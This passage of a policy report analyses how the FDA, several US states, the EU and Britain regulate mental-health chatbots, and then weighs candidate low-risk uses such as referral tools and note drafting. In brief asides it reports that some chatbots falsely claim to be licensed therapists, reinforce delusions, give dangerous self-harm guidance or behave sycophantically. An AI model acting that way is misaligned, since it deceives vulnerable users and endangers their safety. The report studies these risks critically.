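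Enforcement discretion is also less secure than the exclusion. The product may still legally be a device, so the FDA can start enforcing the rules without waiting for Congress. It has used this discretion for limited periods, as in its pandemic policy for digital psychiatric products and its TEMPO pilot.

### Review before sale

Guerrieri's third example is an app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. These products have their own regulation, 21 CFR 882.5801. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the existing regulations for digital therapies cover products without AI and require software validation, hazard analysis, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

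The FDA assigns devices to Class I, II or III, with stricter controls in each higher class. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale, though they still have to meet basic requirements such as registration and the reporting of harms. For the others there are three main routes:

- Under a 510(k) notification, the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on the market.
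- A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low to moderate risk and no such predecessor.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

The first route would be difficult for a generative chatbot that treats depression without a clinician. The existing behavioural therapy products supplement a clinician's care and contain no AI, so they are poor predecessors for a product that replaces the clinician and writes its own replies.

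Claims still matter once a product is a device. The FDA asked its advisers to imagine a chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. It then asked them to suppose that the manufacturer sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose people who had never seen a clinician, extended it to several conditions related to sadness, and finally offered it to children and adolescents. The underlying model could stay the same throughout, but each change would leave the company knowing less about its users or serving more vulnerable ones. Most digital mental-health devices authorised by the FDA require a prescription. To sell one over the counter, a manufacturer must show that people can use it safely and effectively without a prescriber.

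The FDA still clears products with narrow uses. In July 2026, it cleared Motivista, a prescription product for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page run by an app company. Motivista is not a conversational AI.

### Rewriting one chatbot

Five versions of the mood journal show how claims and features change whether it is treated as wellness support or a medical device. The FDA has not ruled on any of them, so the last column is an inference from its guidance and examples.

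| Version | What the company claims | What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Unwind after a busy day" | Comments on an entry and asks a question | Not a device |
| B | "Tracks your sleep and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Adds a log of sleep and exercise | General wellness product |
| C | "Daily coping skills for people diagnosed with anxiety" | Offers one technique from a fixed library | Enforcement discretion |
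| D | "Helps treat your anxiety disorder" | The same as version A | Device that needs review |
| E | "Unwind after a busy day" | Delivers an eight-session course of CBT for anxiety disorders | Open to dispute |

Versions A and D run identical code. The company could turn one into the other by editing its app-store page, which would not change how safe the product is for users.

Version B depends on both its careful phrasing and its link to sleep and exercise, whose value for people with anxiety is widely accepted. Before claiming that chatting with its AI "may help living well with anxiety", the company would have to show that talking to a chatbot is a healthy lifestyle choice and that professionals generally accept its benefit.

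Version E makes the same modest claim as version A but functions as a treatment. The FDA may consider a product's design as well as its advertising, and eight sessions of CBT aimed at anxiety disorders are strong evidence that the company intends to treat them. The company could answer that many healthy people use CBT techniques to handle everyday worries, but that defence would be much more convincing for a single exercise on reframing a bad day at work than for the whole course. A developer with a product like this should ask the FDA how it would be classified before launch. The agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence takes informal enquiries about policy.

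### The dispute over Ash

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a consumer chatbot for daily struggles such as stress and relationship problems. In November 2025, its psychologist Derrick Hull, a salaried employee with equity in the company, asked the FDA's advisers to affirm that generative wellness products can remain low-risk under the current guidance. He argued that people are already turning to generative AI because their needs are unmet, and that a well-designed app can offer meaningful benefits with little risk.

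The case rests partly on Ash's design. Slingshot's slides for the FDA meeting list the app's design principles: it discloses that it is an AI, states that it neither diagnoses nor treats, discourages endless conversations, and directs users to human crisis services when a message suggests high risk. The slides also compare Ash with an unnamed AI "not designed for wellbeing". In one exchange, a user who has just lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The other AI names the Willis Tower and gives its height, while Ash first asks whether the user is thinking of self-harm.

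Ash's reply is clearly better, but Slingshot chose the exchange, and one good answer does not show how often Ash would miss such a message. The company also reported that over ten weeks 72% of users became less lonely and 75% felt more connected. It presented no comparison group, so some users might have improved without the app.

In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, Zuckerman (2025), a former therapist who heads the non-profit think tank National Center for Health Research, challenged the distinction between wellness and mental-health products. She argued that the products overlap because the problems they address overlap, and that someone with poor coping skills may, without much warning, need professional help to prevent a spiral into suicidal thoughts. Adolescents are especially likely to move between the two kinds of problem. A label set at release does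 not account for such changes in a user's condition. She also doubted that people who have refused therapy would carefully read and remember warnings.

One of Slingshot's own examples supports her. A user writes that they have OCD and are worried about being able to wash their hands on a trip. The other AI suggests packing sanitiser and wipes, which might reinforce the compulsion, while Ash asks about the trip and how the user has managed travel before. Ash's response is more careful, but the user is still asking a wellness app for help with a symptom of a psychiatric disorder. They asked despite the disclaimer, and answering well required some knowledge of OCD.

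John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, asked Hull how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use. According to the FDA's summary, Hull pointed to repeated disclosures that the tool cannot diagnose and must be paired with professional care. The company can use disclosures to tell users what it intends, but this does not provide professional care to people who have none, and they have the most reason to download the app.

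The libertarian magazine Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* defends classifying products by what their makers claim. It argues that apps such as Rejoyn and DaylightRx deserve stricter regulation because they are marketed for diagnosed conditions, while wellness chatbots offer only general coping skills. It adds that regulation would make the chatbots more expensive, starting with a registration fee of $11,423 a year. These are reasonable points, and a company can check its claims before launch far more easily than it can predict its users. But the article also praises Therabot, a research chatbot, for reducing depressive symptoms by 51%. A treatment for depression is supposed to do the same, so the example blurs the distinction the article defends.

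Zuckerman told the committee that the FDA lacks the staff to regulate all AI chatbots or wellness products, before or after they go on sale. Her remedy, moving every wellness chatbot into the device category, would add to a workload she already considers unmanageable, unless Congress paid for many more reviewers.

She is persuasive about who the users are, but neither she nor Hull told the committee how often users of a wellness chatbot develop a serious problem, or how often the chatbot makes it worse. Those figures are hard to obtain because the FDA currently does not enforce its harm-reporting rules on wellness products. Regulators could require harm reports without requiring a clinical trial for every journaling app, and the reports would show whether the low-risk label was justified.

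### General-purpose chatbots

These questions mostly do not apply to ChatGPT and similar products, because their makers offer them for any topic and a user's decision to discuss depression does not by itself show the company's intent. The November meeting did not resolve the matter, since its chair, Ami Bhatt, told the committee that broadly available generative AI tools were not the focus.

The law treats similar products unevenly. When asked whether it could act like a therapist, the unnamed AI in Slingshot's slides answered yes and offered to teach CBT techniques, plan exposure exercises and draft safety plans, though it added that it was not licensed. A start-up that advertised the same services as a treatment for anxiety would need FDA review. It is unclear whether a model's description of its own abilities counts as evidence of its maker's intent, because nobody at the company wrote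 that description.

Two researchers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the committee that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance on self-harm, and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. They urged the FDA to act on deceptive therapeutic claims. The agency could do so under an approach based on intended use, because a company that builds or promotes a "licensed therapist" character has made a claim about what the product is for. The agency would find it much harder to regulate an ordinary chatbot on that basis if it makes no such claim and answers whatever people ask.

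### FDA action in 2026

The FDA returned to generative AI on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers all of medicine and proposes no change of policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, describes a risk framework with two axes, much like the IMDRF matrix: what the software does, from supplying information to acting autonomously, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

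The framework does not help a developer decide whether a chatbot is a device. Covington points out that the FDA declined to specify which generative functions are devices or fall under enforcement discretion, and did not connect the framework to device Classes I to III. The paper does make clear that a manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and not only the general-purpose model inside it, so a company that builds a depression treatment on a well-known model cannot rely on that model's reputation.

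The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, counted more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance, and the FDA also plans guidance on clinical evidence. As of early December 2026, the main document for a developer who wants to release a chatbot without review is still the January general wellness guidance, which does not address AI.

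Covington estimates that new rules could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, authorising the first plans for pre-approved software changes in 2020, well before it had formal guidance on them. The first mental-health chatbot it authorises may set the standard in the same way, because the FDA will then have a regulated product to compare wellness apps with.

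## State, European and British rules on AI therapy

A chatbot can break state law even if the FDA imposes no requirements on it. American states license psychotherapists and police misleading advertising, and since 2025 several have applied these powers to AI. Some allow only licensed people to provide therapy, some restrict what companies may claim, and Utah permits mental-health chatbots on certain conditions. A larger group of states requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users. The European Union and Britain rely mostly on medical-device law.

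### Therapy reserved for licensed professionals

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service intended to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" could cover almost any wellness app, but the Act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm.

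The Act also limits how therapists themselves use AI, by dividing their work into three categories:

- Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Therapists may use AI for these tasks.
- Supplementary support includes writing therapy notes, analysing anonymised data and organising referrals. Therapists may use AI here too, but if it records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive written notice and give specific consent. Accepting general terms of use is not enough.
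- Therapeutic communication is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioural concern. It includes reassurance, empathy and feedback on behaviour. Therapists may not let AI do this directly with clients.

Therapists also may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, produce treatment plans without their approval, or "detect emotions or mental states".

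Aldhalimi (2026) compares four states' approaches in *Governing AI for Mental Health* and objects that therapists have to work out for themselves whether a tool is legal, although few have any training in AI. For example, AI may draft therapy session notes because they are supplementary support. But a useful note records how the client was feeling, and software that writes "the client seemed hopeless" has arguably detected a mental state. A cautious therapist would limit the software to recording what the client said.

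Psychoeducation, or teaching people about mental health and its treatment, is another grey area. A web page about panic attacks is clearly educational, but a chatbot that gives the same facts to someone having one will probably also reassure them, and it will adapt its answers to their situation. The exemption depends on whether the product purports to offer therapy, which favours companies that avoid the word. Makers of general-purpose chatbots have the same defence.

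The ban on detecting mental states causes the most trouble for safety features. Suppose a therapist's software scans messages between sessions and sends an alert when a client sounds suicidal. The Act lets AI draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it, but it has no similar exception for detection, so the alert may be illegal even though a human receives it. The ban applies only to licensed professionals, so a consumer app with no therapist could run the same detector.

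The homework coach has a similar problem, because its comments on worksheets are probably "behavioral feedback", which an Illinois therapist could not let it send directly to clients. The mood journal might qualify as self-help, even though nobody supervises its users, so the law could be stricter with the homework coach, which is probably the safer product.

Aldhalimi points out two more inconsistencies. The Act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so a psychologist may face greater liability than a psychiatrist who uses the same tool with the same patient. It also has no exception for FDA-authorised products, so it treats reviewed devices no more leniently than unreviewed ones.

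The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) reuses much of Illinois's wording but fixes several of these problems. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose or treat", leaving out "improve", and does not ban detecting emotions. It exempts research that an ethics board has approved and AI tools that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. A therapist may let AI communicate therapeutically with a client if the two have an established treatment relationship and the client consents. The therapist stays responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for the vendor's algorithms. The homework coach could therefore be legal in Rhode Island.

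The Act's weak point is enforcement. A state health office may investigate any violation, but the Act specifies penalties only for breaches of confidentiality.

Vermont's law took effect when the governor signed it on 17 June 2026. Lynn Currier, who leads the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, campaigned for the bill. She said in VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026) that the main aim was to stop AI bots from providing therapy on their own, even implicitly. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) forbids companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study.

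Vermont's definition of mental health services may be narrower than Currier hoped. It covers services that diagnose, treat or address a person's mental health "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is the final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot only talks and never makes such a decision. The state could answer that a chatbot selects a treatment when it chooses a CBT exercise for a depressed user. The argument would matter a great deal in court, because Vermont treats violations as consumer-protection offences and lets both the attorney general and private parties sue.

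Professionals in Vermont may use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law, as long as they review and approve any mental health services. They may also use FDA-authorised software that a professional has prescribed or recommended. A therapist who reads the homework coach's comments only once a week might not satisfy the review requirement, because clients would already have received them.

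Maine uses the same method. According to the law firm Orrick, the state's law bars anyone from offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The firm says there are exceptions for approved research and for products authorised by the federal health department or its Medicare and Medicaid agency. The FDA is part of the health department, so its authorisation would presumably count.

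### Restrictions on claims

Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, bars AI providers from stating or implying that their system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey of statutes published by an app maker). Fines can reach $15,000 per violation.

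The second rule would cover the chatbot for untreated depression even if its maker made only modest claims for it, because the maker built it to deliver CBT. A general-purpose chatbot might legally hold a similar conversation, since nobody programmed it specifically for that purpose. Federal law is similarly uneven.

Tennessee's law restricts only what companies claim. Since 1 July 2026, they may not say that an AI system is a qualified mental health professional or can do the work of one. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and Moen reports that consumers can sue. The depression chatbot could stay on sale there if its maker called it a "self-guided CBT program" and never compared it with a therapist.

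Colorado also restricts claims, but in more detail. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) bars companies from implying that an AI system's output comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to a therapist's services. It also bars them from claiming that the system provides psychotherapy or that conversations have the confidentiality that therapists guarantee. These rules cover the system's outputs as well as its advertising, so a company may have broken the law if its model tells a user that it is a licensed psychologist, even though no employee wrote the sentence. Federal device law leaves open whether a company is responsible for such a statement.

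Colorado exempts a long list of tools, including those for journaling, psychoeducation, therapeutic homework, mood monitoring, breathing exercises and safety planning. To qualify, a tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and must clearly disclose that it is not a substitute for clinical care. This is the closest any of these states comes to a statutory list of low-risk uses. But the list classifies tools by the name of their task, and it includes safety planning, in which a person at risk of suicide decides in advance how to get through a crisis and a bad answer from the tool could be fatal.

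A second exemption covers products that the FDA has authorised or placed under enforcement discretion, but the same two conditions apply. An app that the FDA had authorised to treat depression would not qualify, because it treats a disorder.

Therapists in Colorado may let AI take part in therapeutic communication only while they are interacting with the client and the system in real time, so reviewing the conversation afterwards is not enough. The homework coach would not meet this requirement. Its therapist would have to rely on the exemption for therapeutic homework and show that the coach does not itself treat a disorder.

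### Utah's permission with conditions

Utah has allowed mental-health chatbots under specific rules since May 2025. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or use what people type to target advertisements. The state's consumer-protection division can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation.

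The law also gives developers an affirmative defence, which protects them from liability even if the accusation is true. To qualify, a developer must file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed mental health professionals took part in developing the product.

Aldhalimi objects that this makes the clinical safeguards voluntary, because a company that doesn't want the defence can ignore them. The law also doesn't define meaningful clinical involvement, so one psychologist's brief review might be enough. These are serious gaps, but unlike a ban, the approach gives a company a reason to write down its safety plan before anyone is hurt, and investigators can later compare the plan with what the company did.

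### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws cover different products, but all address disclosure, protection of minors, crisis protocols and false claims to hold a professional licence.

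New York's law took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours during extended use. They must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. In October 2026 the state also restricted "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots with children, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

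California's law, SB 243, likewise requires disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports will give regulators some of the information they lack about wellness apps, but a count of referrals leaves out the suicidal users a chatbot missed.

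These laws regulate what a product does when a user is in danger, which the bans on AI therapy mostly don't cover. They also conflict with Illinois's approach. New York requires companion apps to detect suicidal thoughts, but a therapist in Illinois may be breaking the law by using software that does so.

### Why the counts differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, adding Utah and leaving out Colorado and Maine. He includes only laws he could read in an official source, which may explain the omissions.

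Maine and Colorado have also passed laws, bringing the total to eight states with a law specifically about AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. The governor signed the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 13 April. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) was signed on 3 June, with an effective date of 12 August.

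Of the eight states, Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont forbid companies to offer therapy through AI without a professional. Nevada is a fifth if its rule on "specifically programmed" systems counts as a ban. Utah permits the products, while Tennessee and Colorado restrict what companies may claim. Counting those last two as bans gives a total of seven, which is too high for a developer who wants to know where a carefully labelled chatbot can be sold.

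Sources also disagree about when the laws take effect. Orrick gives 14 July for Maine, but the Maine Legislature set 29 July for all of that session's non-emergency laws. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives January 2027 for Rhode Island's law, but the bill's text makes it effective on passage, in June 2026. The 2027 date may come from a companion-chatbot law that Rhode Island enacted at the same time, which does take effect that year.

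California is not among the eight. Its legislators were considering a bill to limit AI therapists in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026), which describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy and active listening. Moen reports that the bill had been vetoed by late October. An older California law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, so a character like "Psychologist" may still be a legal risk for its operator.

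Some of these laws may not last. Aldhalimi notes that a December 2025 presidential order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal priorities, and warns that the laws in Utah, New York and Nevada could become targets.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

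Annex III covers only specific health-related uses of AI, although vendors sometimes claim it covers healthcare or mental-health AI in general. These uses include triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. Annex III also lists emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A chatbot that infers sadness from typed words falls outside that definition, but one that analyses the user's tone of voice may fall within it.

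Most therapy chatbots would therefore become high-risk through the other route, the Medical Device Regulation. It treats software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease, but excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. As in the United States, the manufacturer's labelling and advertising are central evidence of that intent.

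The regulation's Rule 11 then determines the device's class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is class I. A notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to inspect devices, has to assess any product in class IIa or above. This requirement makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act.

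The chatbot for untreated depression would very probably be high-risk under the AI Act. EU guidance on software assigns class III to a similar product, a cognitive therapy program that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic findings. The mood journal would not be a medical device if its maker offered it only for reflection. Some simple products have a medical purpose but stay in class I. The AI Act does not treat these as high-risk because their makers can certify them without a notified body.

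Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Medical device law already applies in full to any chatbot that counts as a device, and requires a clinical evaluation.

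The Act's high-risk duties, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to August 2028. A month later the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. For now, developers in Europe should focus mainly on device law.

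### Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technologies, whether a product counts as a device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how much its software does. Treating or monitoring depression is a medical purpose, but helping the general public relax is not.

The second test excludes products that do very little with what the user enters. An app that displays a CBT leaflet or stores a diary would usually fall outside device law, even if people with depression use it. Software that analyses a person's answers and uses them to tailor treatment would usually be a device. A generative chatbot with a medical purpose is unlikely to qualify for this exclusion, because it writes every reply in response to the user.

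The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer such as "this is not a medical device" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. For products that count as devices, Britain can be more lenient than the EU because its rules still derive from older European directives, which put much software in class I and let manufacturers certify it themselves. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

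### One chatbot under each regime

A hypothetical chatbot uses a language model to explain stress, worry and panic to any adult and to describe common coping techniques. It does not diagnose anyone, recommend a personal treatment or present itself as a friend. It discloses that it is an AI and not a substitute for clinical care.

This product is probably legal everywhere in the table, mainly because of what it doesn't claim or attempt to do. But the rules that require a plan for suicidal users apply to companion chatbots, and this product probably isn't one. It could therefore comply with the law in most of these places even if nobody has tested how it responds to a suicidal user. The table's entries are inferences from the rules, since no regulator has ruled on such a product.

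| Regime | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal (FDA) | Wellness product, or under enforcement discretion | A claim to treat an anxiety disorder |
| Illinois | Exempt as an educational resource | Purporting to offer therapy |
| Rhode Island | Exempt as an educational resource | Purporting to offer therapy without FDA clearance |
| Vermont | Probably not a mental health service | Clinical advice or a choice of treatment for a particular user |
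| Maine | Probably legal, since it does not offer therapy | Offering therapy without a licensed professional |
| Nevada | Probably legal | A "counsellor" persona, or programming to deliver a course of CBT |
| Tennessee | Legal | Advertising that it can act as a mental health professional |
| Colorado | Exempt as psychoeducation | Dropping the disclosure, or treating a disorder |
| Utah | Legal; disclosure and data rules apply if it counts as a mental-health chatbot | Selling users' health information |
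| California and New York | Probably not a companion chatbot | A persona and memory that sustain a relationship |
| European Union | Not a medical device or high-risk; must disclose that it is AI | A medical purpose and a device class of IIa or above |
| Britain | Probably not a medical device | A medical purpose, such as managing a user's panic disorder |

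## The candidate low-risk uses, judged one by one

A developer has to judge whether a use is safe as well as whether it is legal. Clinicians, researchers and companies commonly call eight uses low-risk. Three of these, writing notes, training therapists and helping people book care, mostly serve clinics. The other five are psychoeducation, coping exercises, mood journals, homework between therapy sessions and open-ended emotional support, and they bring the AI into conversations about how someone feels. The evidence is strongest for referral chatbots and scripted psychoeducation, while some of the uses that look safest have hardly been studied.

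### Notes and administration for clinicians

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, the engineer Marian Croak lists the administrative tasks that therapists increasingly give to AI: scheduling, appointment messages, session transcripts, draft notes, insurance checks, claims and intake forms. She calls them relatively low-risk but still wants a person to oversee them, because the tools can make mistakes and expose private information.

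Someone usually notices a scheduling mistake when the patient turns up, but a mistake in a note can stay in the record for years. Suppose a patient says they thought about suicide last week, and the draft note reads "no suicidal thoughts". The therapist heard the conversation and can correct the draft in seconds, but if they sign it unread, a doctor in an emergency department may later rely on the note.

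The Academy report says that trials rarely study therapists' informal use of AI for notes. Shankar and colleagues cite work by Blease and colleagues in which 36% of AI documentation contained errors and 70% of psychiatrists reported that documentation had become more efficient. The error figure is hard to interpret because it could include both a misspelt name and a missing suicide risk. The efficiency figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because checking every line reduces the time saved. No controlled trial appears to have measured whether AI-written notes affect patient outcomes.

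Releasing a tool that drafts therapy session notes before clinical trial evidence exists is reasonable, because a developer can measure its accuracy directly by comparing the drafts with recordings of the sessions. The therapist who held the session should approve each note before it enters the record, and the client should consent to the recording beforehand. The tool should leave out diagnoses and risk ratings that the therapist did not make.

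### Training therapists with simulated patients

In training simulations, the AI plays a patient and a trainee practises on it, sometimes with feedback afterwards. No real patient takes part, so a strange or offensive reply does little harm beyond wasting a session.

The more serious danger is that trainees learn bad habits. Because of sycophancy, a simulated patient may accept every suggestion and seem better within twenty minutes. A trainee who has practised mostly on such patients may push a real one too hard. A supervisor who watches the trainee's real sessions should notice, though perhaps not for some weeks.

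Croak considers these tools promising but says their effectiveness needs more research. The closest result in *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2025) comes from HAILEY, an AI system that helps online peer supporters write more empathic messages. Their replies became substantially more empathic when they used it. This result does not show whether the skill lasts once they stop using the AI, or whether a trainee's future patients would do better.

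This is probably the easiest of the eight uses to release early. The training programme should keep human supervision, build its simulated patients without identifiable records, and not let a trainee qualify on the AI's assessment alone.

### Help with finding and booking care

The simplest tools in this group list local services and offer appointments. Others decide what kind of help a person needs, which is much riskier. The US survey *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* tried out a prototype that measured people's distress and then directed them to breathing exercises, self-help, peer support or a crisis line. If such a tool underestimates distress, it could direct someone who needs a crisis line to a breathing exercise.

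Someone who gives up halfway through a booking tool's questions, or who learns from it that they are not eligible, may never contact the service again. The clinic would not know, because that person never became a patient.

Limbic Access is the best-studied example. It is a chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, the English public service that treats anxiety and depression and lets people refer themselves. About 40% of the local services were using it by July 2025, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) by NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

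The chatbot first checks the person's age and location, then collects contact details and other basic information. The person can then submit the referral or continue with clinical questions, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. The answers go into the patient's record for the clinician who will carry out the assessment. If someone reports an acute risk such as suicidal intent, the software directs them to emergency services and sends the clinic a crisis alert, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*.

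Most of this is what a good online form would do, yet Limbic Access is a Class IIa medical device in Britain, probably because it also predicts which disorders a person has. Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, a rival that collects much the same questionnaires, is only Class I. *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world* (Carrington, 2023), the company's announcement of its device status, gives the accuracy of Limbic's predictions as 93%. NICE left Limbic's suggested diagnoses out of its evaluation because, under the NHS manual, nobody should assign a diagnosis-like label before a clinician has fully assessed the patient.

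#### More referrals

In a 2024 study, Habicht and colleagues used data on 129,400 patients to compare 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that used online forms. The Mental Elf's independent review of the study, *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, reports that referrals rose by 15% in the chatbot services and 6% in the others between the three months before launch and the three months after.

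The rise was steeper among some groups that often struggle to get care. Referrals of Black patients rose by 40% in the chatbot services and 4% in the others, and referrals of Asian patients rose by 39% and 8%. The change in waiting times did not differ significantly between the two groups of services.

Because the services were matched, this is good evidence that the chatbot brings in referrals, but it isn't conclusive. The services that adopted the tool chose to do so, and may have changed other things at the same time. The researchers also ran a small randomised experiment, in which people rated the chatbot above both a web form and an interactive chatbot without AI. However, the participants were only imagining that they needed help.

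Attracting patients is a reasonable goal for a referral tool, but it is only the first step. Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, commented on the study and called for research on whether easier access leads to good treatment and outcomes. Wigmore summarised her commentary for Sin's university.

#### Doubtful recovery figures

Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, studied what happened after referral for 64,862 patients at nine services run by one provider. About a third had come through Limbic Access, and the rest by phone, web form, their doctor or another route.

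| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Changed to another level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

It is hard to believe that a referral form caused the result in the last row. Patients chose their own referral route, and those who used the chatbot were somewhat less ill. The researchers adjusted for severity, but they had no demographic information about the comparison group and could not rule out that chatbot users were more motivated. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic.

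If a third of patients used the tool and it raised their recovery rate from 27% to 58%, a service's overall rate would rise by about ten percentage points. But Ni and Jia report a study of Limbic Access in which recovery rose by less than two points after the tool was introduced, from 47.1% to 48.9%. Selection therefore probably explains most of the 31-point difference.

The shorter assessments are more plausible, since the clinician already has the questionnaire answers. But the provider also used those answers to book shorter appointments for milder cases, so some of the time saved came from its scheduling policy.

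#### NICE's decision

In July 2025 NICE allowed the NHS to use Limbic Access and Wysa's assistant for three years while the companies collect better evidence. Most of the evidence so far came from the companies or affiliated researchers. Wysa's evidence consisted entirely of the company's own reports, with no comparison group. NICE nevertheless judged the tools low-risk, mainly because they gather information for a clinician and make no clinical judgements on their own, and because people can still refer themselves in other ways.

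The decision is a useful precedent for releasing a tool before trial evidence exists. The companies must report to NICE every year, pass the NHS's checks on digital products and have agreements in place to generate the evidence. NICE can withdraw its guidance if they don't.

Some risk remains even with a clinician involved. Experts told NICE's committee that the software might present information selectively and steer the clinician towards a wrong diagnosis. The committee also lacked evidence about people whom the tools send elsewhere. Its reasoning would not apply to a consumer app that asks the same questions without a clinic involved.

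A stronger study is feasible. A team including Collins, Taylor and Wilfley randomly assigned 205 people with signs of an eating disorder, none of them in treatment, to different combinations of four chatbot components. The main outcome was whether people went on to use mental health services, the result a tool for finding care should achieve.

### Psychoeducation

A psychoeducation chatbot explains topics such as what a panic attack is, how depression affects sleep or what happens in therapy. Its most dangerous mistakes may be statements that are true for most people but harmful to a particular reader. Calorie advice is ordinary health information for many adults, but it can make an eating disorder worse. Readers with an eating disorder may welcome the advice, so they are unlikely to report it.

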